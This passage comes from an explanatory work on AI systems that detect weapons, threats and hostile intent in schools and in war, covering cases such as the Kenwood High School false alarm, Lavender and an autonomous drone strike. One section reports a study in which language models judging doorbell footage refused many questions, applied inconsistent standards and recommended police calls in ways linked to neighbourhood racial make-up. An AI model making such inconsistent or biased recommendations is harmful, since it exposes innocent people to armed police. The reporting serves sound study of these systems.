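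The school district of Baltimore County, Maryland, uses a rival system from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. Omnilert (2023) announced the project as the largest use of visual gun detection in the United States so far, covering 7,000 cameras. The Baltimore Banner reports a price of $2.6 million for three years. Omnilert's staff check an image first, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The alert then goes to the district's safety staff. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), they either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Principals and others also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

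### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools later published a timeline of what followed:

- 7.04 p.m.: Omnilert's system issues an alert.
- 7.05 to 7.06 p.m.: Two district safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it.
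- 7.17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, he calls the local police station.
- 7.23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The first officer therefore arrived about 17 minutes after the cancellation. (CBS News reported that the cancellation came after the search, which conflicts with the district's timeline.) Police surrounded the students with guns drawn, detained all four, searched Allen and found no weapon. They then showed him the picture that had caused the alert. According to a report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Allen told a local television station that he had been holding the bag in both hands with a finger sticking out, and that the police thought this looked like a gun.

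The software had reported a possible object, but by the time the message reached the officers, it described a suspicious person. That description suggests a purpose, although no one had reported Allen doing anything except holding something.

In a November 2025 report, Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag itself, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen was holding an item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

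The inspector general also examined how the principal initially missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. Someone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff, and heard from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

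Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Investigators heard that principals had attended training in person before the system went live, but could not confirm this because nobody gave them attendance records. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app so that everyone sees them in the same format, and training school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

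The report found no racial bias in the software, on the grounds that it assesses only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects that finding. Allen is Black, and Davis also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no finding about the software can answer. The report's reason for clearing the software is also incomplete, because a program that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Only comparing its errors across groups would show whether it does.

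### The lawsuit of November 2026

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. Their claims, which no court has yet decided, include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. The students want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

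The complaint makes allegations that are not in the official timeline. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the students allege that the alert had a 90 per cent confidence rating and that Omnilert's monitoring staff approved it before sending it on. They say that the officials who cancelled it had recognised the object as a bag of crisps, and that the principal later sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. The officer allegedly then texted her that it was a "bag of chips not a gun", with a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking".

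According to the complaint, as retold in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars and eight officers came, and the officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. The complaint also alleges that one officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

The two disputed facts that matter most for blame are whether the principal knew of the cancellation and what the officers had seen. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports the students' claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, but in the inspector general's report she says she had not noticed it. The students also allege that the officers had the picture of Allen and did not look at it before drawing their guns. Under *Graham v. Connor*, whether police force is reasonable depends on what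 officers knew at the time. The county police made a similar argument in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire*, which said that the officers had acted "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". If the picture was on the officers' phones, a court may have to decide whether information they had not looked at counts as something they knew.

In reply to the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised for what happened to the students, but said that the district's staff had cancelled the alert and that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". It told WMAR-2 News that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This approach accepts more false positives to reduce false negatives, and relies on people to catch the mistakes. At Kenwood, they stopped the false alarm within two minutes,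 but another person then restarted it. The district still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), and describes it as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety.

### The shooting at Antioch High School

The same company's software was running but raised no alert during a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025. Solomon Henderson, a seventeen-year-old student, walked from a restroom to the cafeteria with a 9 mm pistol. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killed a sixteen-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself.

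Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but that Henderson had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the detection software. A better classifier would have made no difference, because the software never received an image of the pistol. Omnilert has since advised schools to turn the software on for every suitable camera, but this would help only where a gun is out in the open.

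An alert might not have prevented the deaths either. Even if the system had worked within the five seconds claimed for this kind of technology, nearly a third of the shooting would have been over, and the police at Kenwood took six minutes to arrive after the principal's call. Visual detection is more useful if an attacker walks some distance with his gun in view. Critics of the school's security, including a former member of the Nashville school board, say that ordinary metal detectors would probably have found the pistol at the door. Henderson had also recently been suspended for threatening a student with a box cutter, so a person who knew his history had some evidence about his purpose that the cameras did not.

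### Scanners at the entrance

Scanners can find a weapon that a student has hidden. Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, has spent more than $5 million on scanners from the company Evolv for 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that they process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30 per cent of entries set off an alert. Nearly all of these roughly 4,200 daily alerts are for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and, by the time officials spoke to the city council, one BB gun in the next.

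The district's chief of staff told councillors that the scanners seem to act as a deterrent. She may be right, but scanners that missed every weapon would also find none. To tell the two explanations apart, the district would need another measure of how many students bring weapons, such as searches or a comparison with schools that have no scanners.

In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners undetected and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused Evolv of making deceptive claims. A 2024 settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. According to Undark, Evolv's technology has also detected weapons that students brought to school.

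A newer type of sensor has done no better so far. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, tries to find hidden weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School tested the system and switched it off after it repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy, but the superintendent said the result was "not near" that. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that the school was a test site, not a working installation, and blamed conditions in the building.

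### What is known about accuracy

According to the inspector general's report, Omnilert's system has sent Baltimore County's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. The students' lawyer claims the county gets 12 false positives a day. Neither figure gives an error rate, because nobody has counted the guns that the cameras missed.

ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes fake guns and is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. Jacobs reports that few independent evaluations of the company's product exist. The Florida district where the clarinet caused a lockdown pays $250,000 for the service, and its officials would not say whether it had ever stopped a real threat.

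Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real settings. He co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Security Journal* on their limitations. According to Undark, there is little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented a shooting at a school or anywhere similar.

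Maryland has begun a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in middle and high schools and report them to police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says the published reports will leave out information about individual schools, which state law protects. Parents at a school like Kenwood may therefore learn how a type of system performs but not how often their own school's system is wrong.

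### Asking language models whether to call the police

All these products rely on people to decide what a person with a gun is doing. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Jain, Calacci and Wilson tested whether language models that accept images could judge conduct. They used GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which much more capable models have since replaced.

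The researchers chose 928 Amazon Ring home-camera videos that residents had posted online in 2019. Each lasted less than a minute and showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. At least two annotators labelled every video, and a third joined when they disagreed. The annotators saw a theft, a break-in or an attempted break-in in 365 videos (39 per cent). In the others, the person waited at the entrance, left it, or talked to a resident.

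Each model received up to ten still frames and a sentence explaining that they showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home. It then had to answer either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" The researchers ran each question three times per video, which produced 2,784 responses to each question from each model:

| Model and question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
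|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, crime | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4, police | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini, crime | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini, police | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude, crime | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude, police | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

The models missed most of the crimes. Claude answered yes 337 times, far more often than the other two, but even if every yes was right, it recognised fewer than a third of the thefts and break-ins. Some may have happened between frames, since the models received at most one frame per second. Yet Gemini recommended calling the police in 46 per cent of its responses, and Claude in 44 per cent.

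Jain and colleagues use the term "norm inconsistency" for a model applying different standards to similar situations. In their example, a person stood at a door looking at some papers. GPT-4 said there was no crime. But when asked about the police, it recommended calling them based on the same frames, because the person seemed to be going through someone else's mail. The annotators had labelled the person as a visitor waiting for a reply.

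Finding no crime and recommending a call to the police are not always contradictory, because a householder can sensibly report someone who has not yet broken the law. But this does not explain why the models gave different recommendations for similar activities. In a statistical model, the activity, the person's appearance and the neighbourhood together explained only 10 to 37 per cent of the variation in the models' decisions.

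The recommendations did not depend on the person's skin tone, but they were associated with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The prompts never mentioned this, so something in the frames must have indicated it. This is a reason to doubt ZeroEyes's claim that its product has no risk of racial bias because it does not use facial recognition or store personal data. A gun detector is simpler than a language model, but withholding information about race does not prove that its errors affect everyone equally.

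The experiment could not test self-defence, because the researchers left out every video with more than one person in it.

### Telling attackers from victims

By 2026, programs could detect violence in the standard video collections fairly well. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) reports the average precision of two trained systems on XD-Violence, a collection of films and online videos with sound. Average precision is close to 100 when a program ranks violent frames above the rest. VadCLIP scored 84.5, and the later Holmes-VAU scored 87.7. A high score shows that a program can detect when violence is happening, but not that it can identify the attacker.

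In *A3Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested video language models on that harder question. They found that none of eleven earlier collections of violent or criminal video had labels for the aggressor and the victim. Their own collection has 2,683 clips, 449 of them without aggression, and 15,004 multiple-choice questions. The simplest questions are about one fact, such as what the aggressive action is or whether the person in the dark jacket is an aggressor, a victim or a bystander. Others combine two facts, and the hardest are about who did what to whom. Many of the wrong answer choices swap the aggressor and the victim, so a model cannot succeed just by recognising the people and the action.

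The 17 models scored below 50 per cent overall and did worse on questions that required connecting more facts. They often identified the person who stood out most in the picture as the aggressor, even when that person was a victim or a bystander. Larger models and models designed for reasoning did only slightly better. Scores on the harder questions improved when the prompt required a model to describe the people and their relationships before answering.

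Unclear footage probably explains little of this. When Baker and colleagues had a second person recheck a sample of the labels, that person disagreed with the original label about who had attacked whom in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The annotators left out roles they could not agree on, so the questions cover the clearer encounters, and a model that fails on these is unlikely to do better when something blocks part of the view.

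Speech could help a model identify an attacker, but few systems use it. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* surveys language-model systems that look for violence or other abnormal events and finds none that uses speech transcripts to detect them. It also notes that the usual tests record which frames are abnormal, but not which evidence a person would rely on. A high score therefore can't show whether a program was just reacting to a raised arm or a dark street.

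Even a perfect score on A3Bench would show only that a model can identify aggressive acts and who committed them, not whether the force was lawful. Its annotators settled disagreements by asking who initiated the aggressive action and who received it, and the clips last 5.75 seconds on average. If a robber punched a shopkeeper and the clip began just afterwards, as the shopkeeper hit him with a broom, this method would label the shopkeeper the aggressor and the robber the victim. A model that gave this answer would be marked correct, and if a security company passed the answer on to the police, they would arrive believing that the shopkeeper was the attacker.

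## Identifying hostile intent in war

In war, who attacked first often makes no legal difference, whereas a shopkeeper who hits a robber with a broom is defending himself because the robber attacked first. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is walking away, eating or asleep, as long as the enemy has not surrendered and is not a captive or too badly hurt to fight. The enemy need not pose an imminent threat. Proportionality still applies, but it compares the expected harm to nearby civilians with the military gain and doesn't count the enemy soldier's own life.

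When both armies wear uniforms, a machine could identify most lawful targets by recognising clothing and vehicles. But many fighters wear ordinary clothes, and civilians sometimes join the fighting. The laws of war protect civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a machine would have to work out who is taking part.

### Direct participation in hostilities

The most detailed answer is the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009. It isn't binding, and some governments dispute parts of it. Under the guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests:

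1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. Direct causation: the harm would follow in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict to the detriment of the other.

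None of the tests mentions a weapon. Experts who advised the ICRC discussed a woman who kept peeking into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the enemy where they were. She carried no gun, but she was taking a direct part in hostilities because her information was being used to direct an attack. The guidance also compares two civilians driving lorries full of ammunition. A driver supplying a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, but one driving from a factory to a port is not, although the lorry itself is a lawful target.

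Suppose a drone films a farmer walking along a track with a rifle on his shoulder, a kilometre from an army patrol. The tests give different results depending on where he is going:

| The farmer's errand | Harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| To shoot hares | No | No | No |
| To leave the rifle at an armed group's store | Possibly, later | No | Yes |
| To drive off soldiers who are looting his house | Yes | Yes | No |
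| To join an ambush of the patrol | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Soldiers may attack only the last of these farmers for taking part. The third may end up shooting at soldiers, but the ICRC does not count necessary and proportionate self-defence against unlawful violence as taking part. Otherwise, looters could make their own attack lawful by provoking their victim into resisting. A fifth farmer might belong to an armed group and regularly fight for it. On the ICRC's view, soldiers may attack him whatever he is doing that day. The drone would record the same walk in all five cases.

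Under the guidance, belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the act and not on the person's motives, because the experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during combat. A man forced to join the ambush can lose his protection, while a driver who has no idea that his van contains a bomb usually keeps it. This makes the test easier for someone who knows the plan. It helps little with camera footage, because the purpose of the farmer's walk is no more visible than his motive. If soldiers are in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to treat him as one.

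### Hostile intent in rules of engagement

Soldiers also follow rules of engagement, their country's orders about when they may use force. The US military's standing rules define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force against American forces or others they are protecting. Soldiers who recognise such a threat may respond in self-defence before the attack begins.

According to the ICRC, hostile intent is not a term in the laws of war, and the experts thought using it to define direct participation in hostilities could be dangerous. Rules of engagement can, for political reasons for instance, forbid soldiers to shoot someone who is taking part in hostilities, and they can let soldiers defend themselves against someone who isn't.

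If the farmer stops and points his rifle at the patrol, the soldiers may fire if they reasonably believe he is about to shoot, even if they don't know where he is going. He may only be using the rifle's telescopic sight to see who they are. Much as in the car park, the soldiers have to predict what he will do in the next few seconds. While he is walking to the ambush with his rifle on his shoulder, he may show no hostile intent at all, though he is already taking part in hostilities. A program trained to recognise either hostile intent or participation would therefore make mistakes about the other.

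### URSA and the loudspeaker

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried to make hostile intent easier to detect by provoking a reaction. According to DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, the programme of the same name (URSA) aimed to pick out threats quickly in cities, where American troops otherwise have to patrol on foot among civilians.

Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) describes a scenario from DARPA. A sensor near a military base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone warns him through a loudspeaker, and he runs inside a building. The system recognises him when he leaves by another door and heads for the base again. A second drone sets off a flash-bang (a loud noise and a bright flash) and gives a sterner warning. A third shines a harmless laser dot at him. He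 keeps walking, and the system sends a human supervisor a summary of what it did and how he responded.

Issuing a warning is better than watching passively, because it gives a lost pedestrian a reason to turn round. How well a warning helps to distinguish attackers from bystanders depends on how differently they respond. Suppose that 80 per cent of attackers ignore a spoken warning, but only 20 per cent of bystanders do. An attacker is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely as a bystander to ignore it. If three warnings were independent tests, an attacker would be 4³ = 64 times as likely to ignore all three. But if the 20 per cent are people who are deaf or don't know the language, they will ignore every spoken warning, and repeating it cannot raise the ratio above 4.

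The flash-bang and the laser partly solve this problem, since a deaf man can see them, but they may also frighten people into behaving oddly. DARPA has described a similar difficulty at military checkpoints, where guards escalate each time someone fails to comply, from hand gestures up to warning shots. The Sociable, reporting on a separate DARPA project to avoid such escalation, notes that under stress some people freeze, some run and some become confrontational. But an attacker could obey the first warning and come back the next day.

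To measure the real percentages, DARPA would need to know how real attackers respond. Volunteers could play attackers and bystanders, but a volunteer playing a bystander knows that the drone won't kill him, so he may not respond as a real bystander would.

DARPA awarded the first contracts in December 2018. *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) names four companies: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology. Kitware, a software company on Soar Technology's team, says that there were three teams in the first phase and that only its own was chosen for the second. Kitware's part included software to detect people in video and recognise the same person later. The system would need both abilities to follow the man through the building, but neither would show why he wants to reach the base.

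DARPA also formed an ethics advisory board at the start, according to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). The advisers could question how the system would treat civilians but couldn't supply the missing data on attackers. Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published error rates for the complete system, so it is unclear whether the warnings worked.

The strongest argument for URSA is that it could give troops more time to decide. Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019) reports that DARPA wanted the system to identify hostile people before troops met them. A soldier facing the farmer's rifle may have a second to decide, but a drone can keep watching because nobody dies if the farmer shoots it down. Arkin saw the same advantage in his ethical governor.

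### Predicting an aircraft's intention

Researchers have published more about identifying hostile intent in aircraft than in pedestrians. Radar can measure an aircraft's position and speed many times a minute, and there are fewer kinds of aircraft than reasons a person might cross a road. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) describe a program that would help a combat pilot judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, and they report 93 per cent accuracy.

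The researchers had no public data to use, so they simulated 500 tracks for each of eight types of target, including fighters, bombers, airliners, helicopters and missiles. Each track lasts 20 seconds and pairs one target with the pilot's own aircraft. The limits on how each type can fly came from experts or historical data, and an optimisation program produced tracks within those limits.

The program first estimates the target's type from its movement and radar reflection, one second at a time. Three classifiers each give a probability for every type. The researchers then combine the results using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of handling evidence that lets a program assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among its members.

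This helps when two types are hard to tell apart. Suppose that a classifier assigns a belief of 0.40 to "bomber" and 0.35 to "airliner". The program divides the difference by the total:

α = |0.40 − 0.35| / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.067

Only that fraction of the belief assigned to each type stays with it, which leaves about 0.03 for "bomber" and 0.02 for "airliner". The remaining 0.70 goes to "bomber or airliner". If the classifier had strongly favoured one type, α would have been close to 1 and most of the belief would have stayed with that type. The researchers argue that it is better to tell a pilot that the aircraft could be either type than to identify it confidently but wrongly.

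The program identified the type of aircraft correctly 88 per cent of the time. When Bhutia and colleagues scored whole tracks, they counted "bomber or airliner" as correct for either one. This makes the accuracy figures look better, but a pilot deciding whether to fire needs to know which it is. The simulated bombers and airliners are also unrealistically alike. Both fly at 75 to 105 metres a second, less than half the cruising speed of a real airliner.

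To predict intent, the program combines the estimated type with three rules from a manual of fighter tactics, which check whether the target is getting closer, whether its nose is pointing towards the pilot's aircraft, and whether it is flying in roughly the same direction when it is behind. But when the researchers generated the tracks, they defined an attacking track as one in which the target points at the pilot's aircraft and closes in. They then used predefined rules to turn each target's type and behaviour into an intent label. The program therefore predicts labels from much the same information that produced them. Its 93 per cent score shows that it can recover the researchers' definition of an attack from a short piece of track.

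A real pilot could meet that definition without meaning any harm. Air forces send fighters to inspect unidentified aircraft up close, which involves pointing towards them and closing in. A hostile pilot could also fail to meet it by firing a long-range missile and turning away. The simulated tracks can't show how often either happens, because no simulated pilot had a purpose.

Other recent work has similar limits. *Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception* simulates ground vehicles moving along a real road network and uses experts' scores for their firepower, defence and mobility. *Explainable Recognition of Complex Flight Maneuvers via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* uses data from people flying nine manoeuvres, such as loops and rolls, in a flight simulator. The manoeuvre labels are more reliable because a loop has a definite shape, but they describe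 what the aircraft did, not why.

### Labels from people who opened fire

Military records could replace simulated data because they contain real encounters, often with a judgement by the people who were there. But a program trained on them could also learn those people's mistakes, as two well-documented cases show.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by airliners and military jets. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The captain fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

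The ship's recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the error. One operator had seen a military code, which may have come from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's crew had warned the airliner repeatedly by radio, but mostly on a military frequency that it couldn't receive. They took its silence as a sign of hostility, a mistake URSA could also make with a deaf pedestrian.

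If a developer had labelled the ship's recordings with the crew's judgement, the training example would have classified a climbing airliner with a civilian code as an attacker. Asking a second expert would have exposed the doubt without settling it, since the captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby American frigate, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

Haste can't fully explain the second mistake, because it developed over hours. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They saw its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and other men load containers into it, and concluded he was preparing another bombing. A drone fired a missile at the car when he reached home, killing Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation,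 and a *New York Times* investigation indicated that the containers held water.

An Air Force review found no violation of the law but blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts were looking for a white Toyota and a bomber, so each ordinary stop seemed to fit what they expected. More footage made the mistake worse, although longer clips usually help when viewers don't know how a fight began.

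The military defended the strike for 19 days before admitting the error. A dataset compiled in that time would have labelled Ahmadi an attacker. The correction came after reporters had visited the house and interviewed his relatives and colleagues. Strikes in remote valleys rarely get that kind of investigation. Killing someone also removes the best evidence of what he was going to do. If Ahmadi had lived, the analysts would have seen him go indoors for the evening and realized they were wrong.

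Failures to identify an attacker are also hard to find. If soldiers hold their fire and the farmer walks past, he will probably be recorded as harmless, even if he was an attacker who had lost his nerve. A program trained on these records would learn when soldiers tend to shoot. If its judgments later matched theirs, its developers could mistake the match for accuracy.

### Lavender and suspected membership

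A military can avoid predicting what someone is about to do by asking instead whether he belongs to the enemy. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli–Palestinian publication, that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to identify members of the enemy in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers said that Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members. The signs it used included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. Early in the war, according to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm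 that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described its systems as tools that help analysts, including a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India (2026), the military's general position is that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Nobody independent has publicly tested Lavender, so the dispute rests on the officers' claims about it and the military's denial.

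According to the officers, Lavender didn't assess hostile intent or anything else about a person's conduct at the time of the strike. Changing phones harms nobody, so it fails the first of the ICRC's tests. It could only be evidence that someone belongs to an armed group, which may make him a lawful target even at home. A score based on months of phone records is a more sensible tool for identifying members than a camera. But people displaced by war also change phones and addresses, so these signs may become less reliable as the fighting goes on.

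Membership also needs a definition. The ICRC counts people as members only if they have a continuing role in combat, which excludes a cook or an accountant who works for the group. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A program trained on those labels would search for similar people. The officers also said that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time in a check of several hundred names. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. But a name counted as right if other intelligence linked the person to an armed group, and that intelligence could contain some of the same errors.

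### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The programs described so far gave information to people, who decided whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August 2026 that a Russian drone of this kind had killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. They were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the targeting system as experimental.

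The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. That drone contained an Nvidia minicomputer, a type that costs a few hundred dollars. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia but buyers can get it through resale markets. The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored images of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course. They said its code also showed which types of target it had learned to recognise.

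From this they worked out that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that, as it approached, the software was supposed to find a suitable object there, probably the propane tanks, and steer into it. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

The missing antennas are good evidence that no operator was controlling the drone at the end. The evidence for its intended target is weaker, since it depends on the investigators' reading of the code and the drone never reached the tanks. Meduza points out that the *Times* photographed two other drones but did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account, according to Outlook India.

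Even if every detail is correct, the account describes only object recognition. The software compared camera images with the appearance of a propane tank. This didn't require estimating anyone's intentions, and there is no sign that the software tried to detect people. The deaths don't show that it mistook civilians for fighters, since it may have recognised the tanks correctly and then hit the building because of a fault in its steering or its estimate of height.

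Recognising the fuel tanks would not have made the attack lawful either. Under the laws of war, an attacker may destroy an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A petrol station may qualify if it fuels army lorries but not if it serves only local drivers, and its tanks look the same in both cases. Whoever chose the station had to judge before launch whether it qualified, and weigh the danger to people nearby. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and argues that this makes it hard to say who intended the deaths.

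He also describes an earlier attack, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within a selected area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. This approach relies on whoever chooses the area to be right that it contains only enemy soldiers. If a farmer walks into it after the launch, his reason for being there will not affect whether the drones attack him.

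## Testing for errors, with and without a human in charge

An autonomous drone might kill a farmer who has wandered among enemy soldiers (a false positive) or fly past an enemy soldier (a false negative). Developers often combine both kinds of error into one figure, accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right. A very accurate system can still be unfit for use, because accuracy doesn't show which mistakes the system makes or how many people each kind harms.

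### A gun lock that is right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose that every gun in the United States has a lock that stops 95 per cent of people who are about to commit a mass shooting and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of people who are lawfully defending themselves. No existing gun lock can do this. Suppose also that 500 people a year attempt a mass shooting, a figure that is not an estimate. The locks would stop 475 of them and miss 25.

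If Americans lawfully defend themselves with guns 70,000 times a year, the lock also blocks 700 defenders. It makes 725 mistakes in 70,500 cases, so its accuracy is 98.97 per cent. A gun with no lock would make only 500 mistakes, by firing for all 500 attackers, so its accuracy would be 99.29 per cent and anyone choosing by accuracy alone would prefer it.

If the number of defensive uses is 1.67 million, the same lock blocks 16,700 defenders. It now disarms 35 of them for every attacker it stops, instead of about 1.5. Both totals come from published surveys, and each survey has since produced a newer figure:

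| Survey | Defensive gun uses a year | Defenders blocked | Share of locked guns held by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crime survey, 2018–2022 | 56,000 | 560 | 46% |
| Government crime survey, 2014–2018 | 70,000 | 700 | 40% |
| Survey of gun owners, 2021 | 1.67 million | 16,700 | 2.8% |
| Survey of gun owners, 2026 | 2.2 million | 22,000 | 2.1% |

The table treats every defensive use as lawful and every block as equally harmful. But a locked gun can still scare someone away, and in the 2026 survey the owner never fired in 76.3 per cent of incidents. The table also leaves out ordinary armed crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Trends and Patterns in Firearm Violence, 1993–2023* (2024) estimates that offenders had a gun in about 2.1 million nonfatal violent incidents between 2018 and 2022, or about 420,000 a year. A lock that also recognised one in twenty of those offenders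 would disarm another 21,000 a year, though a robber can also frighten someone with a locked gun.

### How often people use guns in self-defence

The low estimates of defensive gun use come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, for which the US Census Bureau asks about 240,000 people a year whether they have been the victim of a crime in the past six months. Only people who say yes, and who were present at the time, can then report having used a gun to protect themselves. Azrael, Blocher and colleagues calculate in *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use* (2024) that the results for 2014 to 2018 average 70,040 defensive uses a year, split almost evenly between violent crime and property crime. Bureau of Justice Statistics figures for 2018 to 2022 average about 56,000 a year.

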